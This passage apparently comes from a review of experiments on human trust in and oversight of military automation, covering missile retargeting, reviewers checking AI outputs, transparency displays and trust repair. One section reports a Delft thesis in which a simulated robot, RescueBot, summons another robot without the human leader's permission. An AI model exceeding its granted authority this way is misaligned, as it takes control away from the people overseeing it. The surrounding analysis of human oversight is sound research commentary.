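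These figures are a model's predictions. Barnes and colleagues warn that estimates based on how long a machine can be left alone are useful only if the operator can attend to it on a predictable schedule, which combat seldom allows. An operator's real capacity may therefore be even lower.

### Retargeting missiles in flight

Cummings and Guerlain were helping to design the controls for the Tactical Tomahawk, a US Navy missile that operators would be able to redirect in flight. The Navy expected to launch as many as 128 missiles in one strike. If a new target appeared, such as an air-defence battery that had just switched on its radar, an operator would have to decide quickly which missile to divert.

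Cummings and Guerlain analysed the task with a *decision ladder*, a diagram of the steps between noticing a problem and acting on it. The operator finds out which missiles could reach the new target, compares them, predicts what the strike would lose by diverting each one, chooses a missile and sends the order. Someone who reviews the computer's choice joins at the end, without having made the comparison. Cummings and Guerlain feared that the reviewer would accept the choice whether or not it was right. For example, the reviewer might know from an intelligence report that a second target would soon appear nearby, but not realise that this ruled out the missile on the screen.

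This argument is plausible, and it applies equally to consent and exception. The experiment that followed tested a milder form of help. Sixty-four engineering students trained for about an hour and a half and passed a quiz. They then made two retargeting decisions on paper, using a table of missiles and targets that showed the time left to divert each missile. In one trial, the table also had circles that ranked the possible missiles from poor to best. For half of the students, the briefing included intelligence that was not factored into the ranking and that made the top-ranked missile the wrong choice.

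Students decided significantly faster with the ranking (p < 0.001), and a wrong ranking did not slow them down. Their accuracy with and without the ranking did not differ detectably (p = 0.222). They gave more wrong answers when the ranking was wrong than when it was right (p = 0.024).

The last result is weaker than it looks. Students with a wrong ranking also had an extra piece of intelligence to weigh, which might have caused errors even without a ranking. Cummings and Guerlain also used a statistical test meant for paired answers, but each student saw only one ranked table, so answers given with right and wrong rankings could not be paired. They acknowledge that the test does not establish cause and effect. The finding about speed is more reliable, and it is also worrying, because people who had noticed a conflict would presumably have taken longer.

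The students chose a missile themselves with the computer's advice, rather than approving a choice it had made. But each student decided once with the computer's help and once without it, so the design comes close to testing the same people as deciders and as reviewers. Replacing the ranking with a single chosen missile and an "approve" button would complete the comparison. A third version, in which the computer's choice went ahead unless the student vetoed it before a countdown ended, would show how requiring consent compares with allowing a veto, provided that the researchers counted both the wrong missiles that people let through and the right ones that they delayed or stopped.

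For the next prototype, Cummings and Guerlain had the computer find the missiles that could reach the target, without recommending one, and left the choice to the operator. They gave up a clear gain in speed to avoid a bias they had only weakly demonstrated. This was reasonable for a weapon that nobody had yet operated, and they planned to reconsider it once they had seen how people used the prototype.

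### Route changes for a convoy

In the US Army's RoboLeader experiments, the person's role was closer to that of a reviewer. Barnes and colleagues describe a series by Wright and colleagues in which an operator supervised a convoy of a crewed vehicle, a robotic ground vehicle and an uncrewed aircraft. When something unexpected happened, the agent proposed a new route, which the operator had to judge while watching for threats all around their own vehicle.

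Short text explanations from the agent reduced misuse, meaning excessive reliance on automation, but superfluous information made performance worse. The second result is consistent with the limits on a person's time, since reading what the agent displays leaves less time to check its choice or watch for threats. Barnes and colleagues do not give the size of either effect.

Across the RoboLeader studies, performance also varied with operators' gaming experience, their spatial ability and how well they thought they could control their attention. Barnes and colleagues conclude that training and decision support should suit the individual. These differences also mean that a review procedure tested on experienced gamers may work less well for people with less gaming experience.

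### People who check an AI's answers

The clearest evidence on reviewers in the strict sense comes from office work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 Americans recruited online to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each person saw ten tables, each below a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and marked the statement correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the statements themselves, so they controlled every error.

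The first three statements were either all right or all wrong. Beck and colleagues scored everyone on the remaining seven, of which four were wrong and three were right. The reviewers averaged about 67%, compared with the 43% they would have scored by accepting all seven and the 57% by rejecting them all.

| Error in the AI's statement | Reviewers who caught it |
|---|---|
| Mistyped or invented figure | 82% |
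| Figure from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| Figure that broke the rules for what counts | 31% |

Reviewers could catch the first two kinds of error by comparing the statement with the table. To catch the third, they had to understand the rules, which were printed at the bottom of every screen. They had the same trouble with a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know how companies account for purchased electricity, and only 21% accepted it. A military reviewer would probably notice that the coordinates on a strike proposal did not match the map. It is harder to notice that the building at those coordinates no longer counts as a military objective, and that error is more like the ones most of these reviewers missed.

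More time would not necessarily have helped. Reviewers were under no time pressure and spent an average of 48 seconds on each of the last seven tables. They averaged 54 seconds on wrong statements and 55 on right ones, so here too errors did not slow them down. Time spent was unrelated to accuracy in the raw data, although slower reviewers were somewhat more accurate once the researchers adjusted for age, attitudes and other differences. Beck and colleagues cite other work in which time pressure made people follow an AI's suggestions more closely, so reviewers in a hurried headquarters may catch fewer errors than these did.

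Half of the reviewers had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's, which made them reject less often. They accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher than the other group's (68% against 66%), but this difference disappeared in the adjusted analysis. The abstract mentions only the harmful effect, which makes the requirement sound worse than it was.

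If a military reviewer can approve a strike with one click but must write a justification to reject it, the reviewer will probably reject fewer strikes, and some of the missing rejections would have saved lives. Making both answers equally laborious would remove the incentive to approve, but reviewers would complete fewer checks per hour.

### When suspicion pays

Beck and colleagues also found that people with a negative view of AI were more accurate reviewers overall because they missed fewer errors. They rejected more statements, both right and wrong. This finding comes from about 1,200 participants who had answered questions about their attitudes a week earlier.

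This result depends on how often the AI was wrong. A reviewer improves on the agent only if they stop more wrong proposals than right ones. If *e* is the share of proposals that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of right ones that the reviewer rejects, the condition is

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

In this experiment, *e* was 4/7, so a reviewer who caught 70% of the errors would have improved on the AI even while rejecting 90% of its correct statements. With an agent that is wrong 5% of the time, the same reviewer does more harm than good if they reject more than 3.7% of its correct proposals. An army that selected sceptical reviewers based on this study could therefore make a good system worse.

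The condition treats a wrong strike and a wrongly cancelled one as equally bad. If a wrong strike is ten times as bad, the reviewer can reject up to 37% of the correct proposals and still be worth having. Commanders and lawyers have to decide how much worse a wrong strike is, because no experiment can determine that.

Reviewers who saw three wrong statements at the start were no more suspicious of the remaining seven than those who saw three right ones. Dzindolet's students had lost trust in an aid after seeing it fail, but apparently nobody told these reviewers which statements had been wrong, so they could calibrate their trust only by catching the errors themselves.

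The study has no group that extracted the figures unaided, so it cannot show that reviewing is worse than doing the work oneself. People who misunderstood the rules might have made the same mistakes without AI.

### Recording one's own judgment first

A common proposal is to make reviewers write down their own answer before they see the agent's. The evidence comes from people who received advice from an agent rather than reviewing its choices. Participants in the drone experiments by Holbrook and colleagues answered before they heard the robot, but when it disagreed they still switched to its answer more than half the time. The West Point cadets also answered first, and they changed their minds far less often. The drone experiments show that answering first does not guarantee independence, but neither study can show whether it helped, because neither had a group that saw the advice first.

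Requiring reviewers to reach their own answer also takes away most of the time that the agent was supposed to save, because they have to do the whole task again. An army could instead require it for a random sample of proposals. In the earlier example, judging one proposal in ten independently would take 18 minutes of every hour. The army would learn how often the officer and the agent disagree, but the check would not protect anyone affected by the other 54 proposals.

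### Holding the reviewer accountable

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, gave students and commercial pilots simulated flight tasks with automated aids. In both groups, people who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors.

In a paper that probably concerns the same pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues report that telling pilots they would have to answer for the result had no significant effect on their performance. They found a benefit only when they compared pilots afterwards by how accountable the pilots said they felt. Careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel accountable, in which case telling careless pilots that they will be held accountable would not make them careful.

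In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those whom the researchers held accountable. The researchers suggest that accountability made people check the less reliable aid more carefully, but the difference would also have disappeared if accountable students had done worse with the better aid. Each combination of reliability and accountability had only about 13 students, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone bases a procedure on it.

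These studies all tested people acting on an aid's advice. The nearest evidence on accountability among people who review an agent's choices comes from Beck and colleagues, who offered half of their participants a bonus if they were among the most accurate 10%. The bonus did not improve accuracy. It was only 75 pence, and a chance to earn money is a poor substitute for the threat of a court martial, but Beck and colleagues also suggest that participants were already doing their best. Accountability can make reviewers check more carefully, but it can't help them if they don't understand the rule that the agent has broken.

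### Adding a second person

Two reviewers should catch more errors than one if they miss different ones. If each of them misses 30% of wrong proposals and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 9%. The gain disappears if they overlook the same things, as two people with the same training might. It also disappears if sharing the job makes each person less careful and raises their individual miss rate from 30% to 55%, because both would then miss about 30% of wrong proposals, the same as one person working alone.

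Psychologists call this loss of effort *social loafing*. The NASA report *Automation* cites an experiment in which people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. The report's second study compared 48 students who worked alone with 48 pairs on a simplified flight simulator. An automated aid announced events and told the students which button to press. It gave six wrong instructions and failed to announce six events, but the students knew that the gauges and map on the same screen were always accurate.

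On average, crews followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions and missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events. Having a partner made no significant difference to either number. With a standard deviation of 1.88, however, a comparison of 48 crews of each kind could easily have failed to detect a benefit of half an error per crew.

The co-pilot was also a poor stand-in for a second reviewer. Only the pilot could press the buttons, and no instruction had to wait for the co-pilot's approval. The co-pilot watched the same screen while working through a sheet of 75 multiplication problems. The study therefore provides little evidence about two officers who each judge a proposal without seeing the other's answer. Their mistakes are more likely to be unrelated under that arrangement, though it doubles the hours of work.

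The same study tested three other remedies. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction from the aid had no effect, and telling students in training that they must verify every instruction did not significantly help. Only training that explained how people over-rely on automation, and described the two kinds of error, reduced the number of wrong instructions that crews followed. They followed 2.59 on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but the training did not help them catch events that the aid failed to announce.

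Even with that training, crews followed 43% of the wrong instructions, although they could have caught each one by glancing at the gauges or the map. In the report's first study, students followed an average of 3.92 of six wrong instructions, even though they thought the aid was right only 82% of the time, less than its actual 94%. Students who felt that the aid had relieved them of some responsibility tended to make more errors of both kinds.

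## Experiments on explanations, errors and the repair of trust

In the NASA flight simulator, training people to check an automated aid solved only part of the problem. Designers can also change the agent so that it explains its reasoning, reports its uncertainty or apologises after a mistake. In most experiments on these changes, participants report afterwards how much they trust the agent.

Higher trust in an agent is an improvement only if the agent is reliable enough to warrant it. Suppose target-recognition software is right 90% of the time by day and 60% at night, and an officer rates it five out of seven for trust in both conditions. One explanation raises both ratings to six, while another leaves the daytime rating at five and lowers the night-time rating to three. Only the second improves calibration, even though it reduces average trust.

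Better calibration may not lead to better decisions. If the officer has no other sensor to consult at night, doubting the software won't reveal which of its answers are wrong. Decisions can also change without anyone knowing whether they improved. In *Black Box Warfare*, for example, explanatory features narrowed the gap between AI and human sources, but that result does not show that officers approved the right strikes.

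### What an agent can show

*Transparency* is how much an agent shows about its aims, reasoning, predictions and uncertainty. Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model in 2014 to organise this information. They based it on Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives their surroundings, understands what they mean and predicts what will happen next. The model has a level of information to support each step.

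In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) based a display on the model for a small ground vehicle that travels with an infantry squad.

| Level | What the agent shows | On the robot's display |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, goals and plans | The robot's position, with green, yellow or red icons for its sensors, battery, mechanical condition and communications |
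| 2 | Why it chose this action over another | Red and green zones for shelling, radio reception and terrain |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how sure it is | The expected state of the same four resources at the end of the route, and fainter or more solid zones to show uncertainty |

If the robot leaves the direct path, a soldier with level 1 alone can see it turn and see that its battery is yellow. Level 2 adds a red shelling zone across the direct path, which suggests a reason for the detour. Level 3 adds that the battery will be red by the end of the route, so the soldier can decide now whether the detour is worth it.

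The soldier has to infer the robot's reasoning from the display. If the direct path crosses both a shelling zone and rough ground, the display marks both but does not show which one made the robot turn. An experiment with this display therefore tests the value of a better map as much as that of an explanation.

### Adding one level at a time

Boyce and colleagues randomly assigned 45 college students to three groups of 15. The first group saw only the robot's status, the second also saw the hazard zones, and the third saw the full display. The students watched the robot complete six simulated routes and answered questions about what it was doing. They did not control it or make any decisions for the squad.

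| | Status | Status and zones | Full display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on four questions that every display could answer | 78.2% | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| Correct on why the robot's resources had fallen | 31% | 86% | 79% |
| Trust before the task (11 to 77) | 54.6 | 57.2 | 61.5 |
| Trust after the task | 52.7 | 60.7 | 60.1 |
| Workload | 38.1 | 37.2 | 41.4 |

The researchers predicted that comprehension would rise with each level, and they claim partial support because a combined test of the four shared questions was significant (p = 0.014). The averages do not support the prediction, since they are almost identical and the group with the most information scored lowest. No two groups differed significantly on any single question.

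Students who could see the hazard zones did far better on questions about hazards, but the other group's display showed no hazards. The researchers therefore left those questions out of the three-way comparison as unfair. Adding predictions and uncertainty to the zones made no detectable difference to comprehension (p = 0.978).

Trust rose by about 3.5 points among students with the zones and fell slightly in the other two groups. This difference in how trust changed was barely significant (p = 0.045), and a different trust questionnaire found no significant difference (p = 0.677). Workload did not differ significantly either, but with groups of 15, the study could easily have missed a moderate increase. Boyce and colleagues say the study is best treated as a pilot.

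The most useful result from Boyce and colleagues may be the students' answers when asked at the end which parts of the display had helped. Eleven students in the group with status and zones named the zones, but only three in the full-display group did. Twelve students with the full display named the current status icons, and none named the predictions or the uncertainty. With more to look at, they seem to have relied on the simplest part of the screen. This fits the RoboLeader finding that superfluous information made operators perform worse. Boyce and colleagues suggest that the predicted icons looked too much like the current ones, so drawing them differently might have worked better.

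The experiment measured comprehension and trust, but it could not measure calibration because the robot's reliability did not vary between groups. Later studies of one-way communication share this problem. *Bidirectional Communications in Human–Agent Teaming* (Wright, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2022) summarises several in which people trusted a more transparent robot more and found it more intelligent. In one, people considered a robot more trustworthy when it communicated its uncertainty and predictions, although it was no more reliable than before. This increase in trust might have corrected too little trust or produced too much. A manufacturer could presumably get the same increase by adding a good display to an unreliable robot.

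### Letting the soldier answer back

All these displays send information only from the robot to the person. A later version of the transparency model treats the exchange as two-way, because each side has to keep track of the other's goals and beliefs. A soldier who can see that the robot has misinterpreted an order can correct the error before the robot acts.

Wright and colleagues tested this with 32 participants recruited through a university, whose average age was about 20. Each worked with a robot in a simulated cordon operation. While the robot searched a building, the participant watched the road for threats and reported the people and vehicles that passed. One panel on the screen showed the robot's goal, its priority and the loss it expected. Another showed the robot's estimate of the participant's goal, priority and potential loss.

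Whenever a person entered the area, the robot asked the participant whether it had correctly identified who the person was and what they were doing. If the participant said no, it offered three alternatives, one of which was always correct. For some participants, the robot accepted the answer without comment, a style the researchers call *directive*. For the others, it reviewed the answer and said whether it agreed, a style called *nondirective*. Everyone completed one session in light traffic, with something new to identify about every ten seconds, and one in heavy traffic, with something new about every five.

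The amount of traffic affected performance more than the robot's style did. Style had some effect on response times and workload, possibly because only one version gave feedback. Unlike the students who monitored the squad robot, these participants made judgments that could be right or wrong, so the experiment measured decisions as well as trust.

The experiment cannot show that two-way communication is better than one-way, because both robots asked questions and took answers. With about 16 people for each style, it was likely to detect only very large differences between the styles, of around one standard deviation. The list of alternatives also made correction unusually easy, because a real robot that mistakes a shopkeeper for an insurgent may not include "shopkeeper" among its guesses.

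People may also not question a robot even when they can. Wright and colleagues describe an earlier study in which participants guided a robot through a congested area, and each could ask the other questions. Most participants answered the robot's questions, but none asked it any, because they thought they could judge its state from its performance. An army that wants soldiers to correct a robot's misunderstandings may therefore need the robot to start the conversation.

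### When a robot explains itself and is still wrong

Much of the early research on transparency used agents that made no mistakes. Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019) describes an experiment, led by Julia Wright, with a robot that sometimes made them. Participants watched simulated teams of soldiers and a small robot move through a training course, and evaluated the robot. The soldiers always responded correctly to events, but the robot occasionally misunderstood the situation and did the wrong thing. It always gave the reasons for its actions and the outcome it expected, and in some trials it also showed the logic of its decisions.

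People who had seen the robot make an error trusted it less and expected it to be less reliable in future than people who had not, even when it explained more of its reasoning. Their ratings recovered slowly if the robot made no more errors, but they stayed less confident in their own assessment of its reliability for the rest of the trials. The extra explanation raised trust only in how the robot collected or filtered information. The Army's account gives no sample size and no figures for any of these effects.

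Trust ought to fall when a robot turns out to be unreliable, so a drop in trust does not necessarily mean that the explanations failed, although the account's title could suggest that they did. Slow recovery can also be reasonable. Someone who keeps a simple tally and sees a robot's first failure on the fifth event would put its reliability at 80%. After 15 more events without a mistake, the tally would reach 95%, still below the 100% of an observer who had seen 20 straight successes.

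The lasting loss of confidence also makes statistical sense. If a robot succeeds 19 times out of 20, its true reliability could plausibly be anywhere between 75% and almost 100%. If it succeeds all 20 times, the range is 83% to 100%. Judging whether participants lowered their ratings too far would require comparing the ratings with the robot's actual error rate.

There is some evidence that participants overgeneralised, because they also rated the unreliable robot as less likable, less animate and less safe, although its mistakes were failures to understand a situation. Lee and See would call this low specificity. Explanations could help, because a soldier who hears "I am stopping because the road is blocked" but can see that the road is clear knows that this decision is wrong, and doesn't have to stop trusting the robot altogether. This experiment asked participants to rate the robot, so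 it can't show whether people use explanations this way. An experiment that tested this would have to ask them to accept or reject individual decisions.

Participants also had unusually good evidence of the robot's mistakes, since the soldiers beside it always did the right thing. In a real patrol, the soldiers may be just as wrong as the robot.

### An apology after a missed danger

Researchers use *trust repair* to mean whatever an agent does to win back trust after it has let someone down. Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt (2022), in *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, ran the same online experiment with 64 civilians and 65 members of the Dutch armed forces. Participants watched first-person videos of a search through two abandoned houses in virtual reality. In each house, a different drone flew ahead and reported at the start of every floor whether it had detected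 danger.

On the first floor, the drone correctly warned of an obstacle, such as a laser tripwire. On the second, it reported that the way was clear, but the searcher then encountered a thief or a smoking bomb, neither of which did any harm. The drone then either said nothing or apologised. In one house, for example, it blamed a faulty signal from its infrared camera and added, "I am sorry this put you in danger." On the third floor, it again reported that the way was clear.

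Participants rated their trust after the first floor, immediately after the failure, and again after the third report, before learning whether it was right. One of the two drones also gave a certainty level with each report. It reported danger on the first floor with 80% certainty, and reported the next two floors clear with 70% and 75% certainty.

| Average trust (1 to 6) | Civilians | Soldiers |
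|---|---|---|
| Before the failure | 4.45 | 4.19 |
| After the failure | 2.73 | 2.71 |
| After the third report | 3.29 | 3.43 |
| Share of the lost trust regained | 33% | 49% |

Civilians' trust rose by 0.80 points after an apology and by 0.34 points without one, a significant difference (p = 0.027). The apology had no significant effect on soldiers' trust (p = 0.174). Overall, both groups had more trust in the drone that stated its certainty, but this significantly reduced the fall in trust after the failure only among civilians.

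Kox and colleagues suggest that the apology did not suit military culture. In a debriefing, some soldiers said that "I was wrong" would be normal but "I am sorry" would not. Culture can affect how people respond to a robot's manner. In a study cited by Wright and colleagues, Chinese participants were more willing to accept suggestions from a robot that spoke indirectly, while German participants were less willing. However, the drone in Kox and colleagues' experiment always expressed regret and gave an explanation together, so it can't be determined which of the two the soldiers failed to respond to.

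It is also not clear that soldiers and civilians responded differently. The apology had a significant effect on civilians but not on soldiers, which doesn't establish that the two effects differ, and the paper reports no direct test. If the apology raised soldiers' trust at all, the published statistics imply an effect of about 0.36 standard deviations, compared with 0.58 for civilians, and the samples are too small to distinguish the two. The soldiers were also all men, while only about half of the civilians were.

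The soldiers regained about half of the trust they had lost, a larger share than the civilians did. Their trust rose by an average of 0.73 points, close to the rise among civilians who had heard an apology. Perhaps the soldiers were more used to equipment that fails and then works again.

### Whether the drone deserved to be forgiven

The apology made civilians trust the drone more, even though the explanation was a reason to trust it less. If a faulty infrared signal caused the drone to miss a thief and nobody has repaired the camera, its next report of an empty floor is suspect, so a careful listener might have become more cautious on the third floor. The drone had given no new evidence of its competence by the final rating. The increase therefore shows that words can restore trust, but not that the restored trust was justified.

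Part of the increase could also come from the questionnaire. One of its eight statements was "The drone cares about my wellbeing", and participants are likely to rate a drone higher on that item when it has just said sorry for putting someone in danger, regardless of how reliable they think its sensors are.

The certainty figures are more useful for calibration. Reports with certainties of 80%, 70% and 75% should contain 0.75 errors on average (0.20 + 0.30 + 0.25). One error in three reports was therefore roughly what the drone had led participants to expect, so they had less reason to revise their opinion of it than they did with a drone that had sounded sure. The smaller fall in civilians' trust is what should happen if people take the figures into account.

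Stating uncertainty also did not lower trust before the failure, when civilians trusted the two drones almost equally. After the failure, they rated the one that had stated its certainty 0.43 points higher. However, each drone gave only three reports, so participants could not check whether 70% certainty meant being right seven times out of ten. A drone that stated the same figures but was right only half the time might have gained just as much trust.

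The experiment did not measure decisions, because the person in the video kept walking regardless of what the participant thought. The drone's advice to "move forward" came with 70% certainty that the floor was clear, which left a 30% chance of danger. Someone searching a real house might well have proceeded carefully even if they trusted the drone's figures.

### An agent that acts without permission

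An agent can lose trust by giving bad information, as the drone in Kox's experiment did, or by exceeding its authority, even when its action helps the mission. In *Put Words into Action*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Kroon (2025) put 30 people in charge of a simulated search-and-rescue team with two robots. RescueBot explored independently, and HelperBot followed instructions. RescueBot had to ask the human leader before using HelperBot.

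About four minutes into the mission, RescueBot sent for HelperBot without asking. It then promised to do better. For half the participants, it also switched to a more deferential mode in which it recommended actions and left more of the decisions to the leader. These participants got one button to forbid RescueBot from using HelperBot and another to restore permission.

| Average trust score | Promise only | Promise and reduced authority |
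|---|---|---|
| Before the violation | 66.3 | 63.8 |
| After the violation | 60.2 | 61.7 |
| At the end | 58.8 | 55.1 |

Neither strategy repaired trust, which fell by a further 1.4 points after the promise alone and 6.6 points when RescueBot also gave up some authority. (The thesis also lists the second fall as 5.9 points, which does not match its averages.) The difference between the two falls was not significant (p = 0.147), so the results do not show that giving up authority made the fall larger.

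The violation reduced trust by an average of about four points, or around 5% of the scale, so there was little to repair. The failure in the Dutch house search reduced trust by about a third of the scale. Some participants apparently did not notice the violation, or did not mind it. One wrote afterwards that the robots had acted entirely on the participant's own decisions, and another thought full control was unnecessary as long as the robots kept reporting what they were doing.

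Technical problems may also explain the continued fall in trust. Each step of the simulation took about a tenth of a second at first and more than a second near the end of the mission, and participants complained about slow robots and long silences. The last trust rating came at the end, so it may partly reflect these problems.

Kroon suggests that the extra button hindered the recovery of trust by adding to the leader's workload. But among participants who had the button, those who reported a higher workload tended to recover more trust, or lose less of it (a correlation of 0.56). The group had only 15 people, so neither Kroon's interpretation nor the opposite one is secure.

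How people used the button may be more informative than their trust scores. Nine of the 15 used it to stop RescueBot from calling on HelperBot, and judging by the counts, five of them later restored permission and left it in place. Most of these leaders wanted the power to restrict the robot, and many of those who used it did so only for a while, which a trust questionnaire would miss. The correct trust score would also be hard to determine, because RescueBot's request could be good for the victims and still be something it had no right to decide. Measuring whether the button improved leaders' decisions would require comparing rescues with and without it, and the thesis does not report this comparison.

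### Estimating trust from the body

Every trust score in these studies comes from a questionnaire, which interrupts the task and records only how the person felt at that moment. Commanders are unlikely to fill one out during an operation. Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, tried instead to estimate trust from physiological signals and from how people used the system.

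Twelve participants, most with a background in science or engineering, worked with simulated software that searched satellite data for troop movements. They could accept its finding or open a review screen and examine the images and other data before agreeing or disagreeing. They also had to choose places on a map for the satellites to photograph, so checking the software took time away from that task.

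Each participant came in on four days and worked with a different version of the software each day. The software was right 67% of the time on two days and 84% on the other two, and it explained its confidence in either terse or natural language. The researchers told participants that they would work with a different system each day, but not how reliable it was or how its language would vary. Every 45 seconds, the task paused and participants rated their trust in the system on a slider, giving 2,304 ratings in total.

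Throughout the task, sensors recorded heart activity, breathing, skin conductance, eye movements, and the brain's electrical activity and blood oxygen. The researchers also recorded behaviour, such as the share of verdicts that a person reviewed or disagreed with, and collected background information through questionnaires. They derived 680 measurements from these data, used a statistical procedure to discard those that added little, and then estimated trust with a linear regression on the rest, about 320 on average.

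To test the model, the researchers set aside one of the six trials from every session, built the model on the rest and predicted the ratings in the missing trials. They did this ten times with different trials. The average score, called Q², was 0.64, which means the squared errors were 36% as large as those from always guessing the overall average. The typical error was about 0.13 on a slider from 0 to 1.

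This is less impressive than it sounds, because the model had already been trained on data from the same people using the same version of the software on the same day. Some participants always gave high ratings and others always gave low ones. With only 12 people, a few facts about age and attitudes are enough to tell them apart, so the model could have learned each person's usual rating without learning much from their heart or brain data. The model should be compared with a simple rule that predicts each missing rating from the person's average for the rest of that session, but the paper does not report how well such a rule would have done.

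Rindfuss and colleagues acknowledge that predictions became worse when they left a person's data out of the model entirely. The model was also less accurate for people whose trust changed sharply, although a continuous measure is supposed to catch sudden changes. They accept that nobody could wear all six sensors in a real operation, but they have not yet tested how much accuracy would be lost with fewer.

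The behavioural measures are easier to collect but ambiguous. A person who stops reviewing verdicts may trust the software or may be busy with the map. The model also can't be more accurate than the ratings used to build it. The researchers checked the slider against a standard 12-item trust questionnaire and found good agreement (an adjusted R² of 0.72), but both are self-reports.

The study therefore tested how well a model can predict people's reported trust. It did not test whether they trusted the 84% version more than the 67% version by an appropriate amount, or whether they classified the satellite data correctly. Detecting high trust does not help a commander judge whether that trust is a problem unless the system also has a good estimate of its own reliability. A system with such an estimate can display it to users. In the transponder experiment, which did not require sensors, participants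 who knew how reliable their aid was used it more appropriately.

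## Field exercises and long collaborations

Most participants in these experiments worked with an agent for no more than a few hours. Soldiers using a real system would get to know it over months, share it with colleagues and have other duties. A few studies have reproduced some of these conditions, usually with less experimental control.

### Three months with an adviser

In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) followed 62 US military cadets (average age 19) through a three-month course in military strategic studies. They randomly assigned 41 cadets to a humanoid robot called Furhat and 21 to a human adviser. In simulated command-and-control missions, both kinds of adviser gathered intelligence, checked targets and analysed threats.

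After the final simulation, each cadet had to decide who should die in an imaginary war.

| Option | Who is sacrificed | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All soldiers, no civilians | 6 million |
| 2 | Most soldiers, few civilians | 6 million |
| 3 | A balance of both | 5 million |
| 4 | Most civilians, few soldiers | 5 million |
| 5 | All civilians, no soldiers | 4 million |

The cadets first answered alone. They then read their adviser's recommendation to minimise total deaths, which pointed to option 5, and answered again. Finally, the adviser recommended minimising civilian deaths, which pointed to option 1, and the cadets answered a third time. The dilemma has no agreed right answer, so following the advice can't be scored as automation bias.

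| | Human adviser | Robot adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer after the first advice | 10 of 21 (47.6%) | 20 of 41 (48.8%) |
| Of these, changed again after the opposite advice | 10 of 10 | 18 of 20 |
| Median answer: alone, after first advice, after second | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 3, 2 |

Of the 30 cadets who changed their answer after the first advice, 16 eventually returned to their original answer. Tossell and colleagues describe the other 14 as having integrated the new advice, with lasting changes to their moral stance.

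Their other figures suggest that the first advice had almost no lasting effect. In all, 34 cadets changed their answer after the second advice, so six of them had not changed it after the first. By the end, 19 cadets were closer to protecting civilians than when they started, and only one was further from it. These 20 must be the 14 who did not return to their original answer and the six who moved only after the second advice. So 13 of the 14 had moved back past their original answer, in the opposite direction from the one the first advice recommended.

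Tossell and colleagues call the return towards civilian protection a "moral rebound", in which people reassert their own values after giving way. But the cadets may have followed the latest advice both times. Most had initially leaned towards protecting civilians, so following the second recommendation looked much like returning to their own view. Giving half of the cadets the recommendations in reverse order would help to separate these explanations. If cadets were reasserting their values, those whose second recommendation was to minimise total deaths should return to near their original answer and not move past it.

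The final answer also came straight after the final advice, so the study cannot show how long any change would last.

### Whether the robot was as persuasive as the person

Tossell and colleagues conclude that robots can influence moral judgments as effectively as human advisers, but finding no significant difference between such small groups does not establish this. An *equivalence test* addresses the problem by checking whether the data rule out any difference larger than a margin chosen in advance. Tossell and colleagues chose a margin of 0.75 points on the five-point scale but do not report the test's result.

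The margin was also wide. About half of the cadets changed their answer after the first advice. If they moved an average of 1.5 options, the whole effect of the advice was about 0.73 points, so a robot with no influence would have differed from the human adviser by less than the margin.

The share of cadets who changed their answer differed by only one percentage point between the robot and the human, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 25 points lower for the robot to 27 points higher. The unequal group sizes add little to this uncertainty, since having 31 cadets in each group would have reduced the margin of error only from about 26 points to 25. Reducing it to 10 points would take roughly 190 cadets in each group.

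The study also had no group that answered again without advice, and some cadets might have changed their answers anyway. But those changes should go in both directions, and the published test statistics imply that nearly everyone who changed moved in the direction the first advice recommended. The advice therefore probably had a real effect. It is less clear that the adviser had one, because both groups received the same recommendations in writing. An unsigned note stating that option 5 had the fewest deaths might have persuaded just as many cadets. One cadet in the human group wrote, "I do not remember who the SIEMA was", using the course's acronym for the adviser.

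Equal results could therefore mean that the robot and the human were equally persuasive, or that neither had any effect. The cadets who practised on radar images did obey a human coach for much longer than they obeyed a robot, but that coach spoke to them and repeatedly refused to let them stop, which is stronger social pressure than a written recommendation.

Every cadet had also collaborated with the robot for three months, so the study can't show whether familiarity made the robot more persuasive, less persuasive or neither. Tossell and colleagues acknowledge that this remains unclear. A third group that first met the robot on the day of the dilemma would have allowed a comparison.

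The groups differed more in the cadets' written explanations than in their choices. Several cadets in the robot group questioned whether a machine could give moral advice at all, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Nobody in the human group questioned their adviser's capacity for moral reasoning, although one called him an idiot. Yet a similar share of answers changed after the robot's advice as after the human's, which is another case in which stated trust did not match behaviour.

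At each stage, at most 8% of the explanations said that the cadet was just following the adviser. Tossell and colleagues take this as evidence against unthinking obedience, but it is weak because people often don't know what changed their minds, and a future officer may be reluctant to admit to following orders on a question like this one.

### A four-legged robot on a practice raid

In another study, researchers took a four-legged Boston Dynamics Spot robot into the field with West Point cadets during summer training. The cadets carried out a practice raid in an urban area and an attack from dense woods. The cadet acting as platoon sergeant decided which squad could use the robot. A trained researcher followed the squad and used a tablet controller to make the robot carry out the cadets' spoken commands.

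Afterwards, 55 cadets rated the robot on five traits and answered a separate questionnaire about how much they trusted it. About two-thirds had no previous experience with military robots.

| Trait | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|
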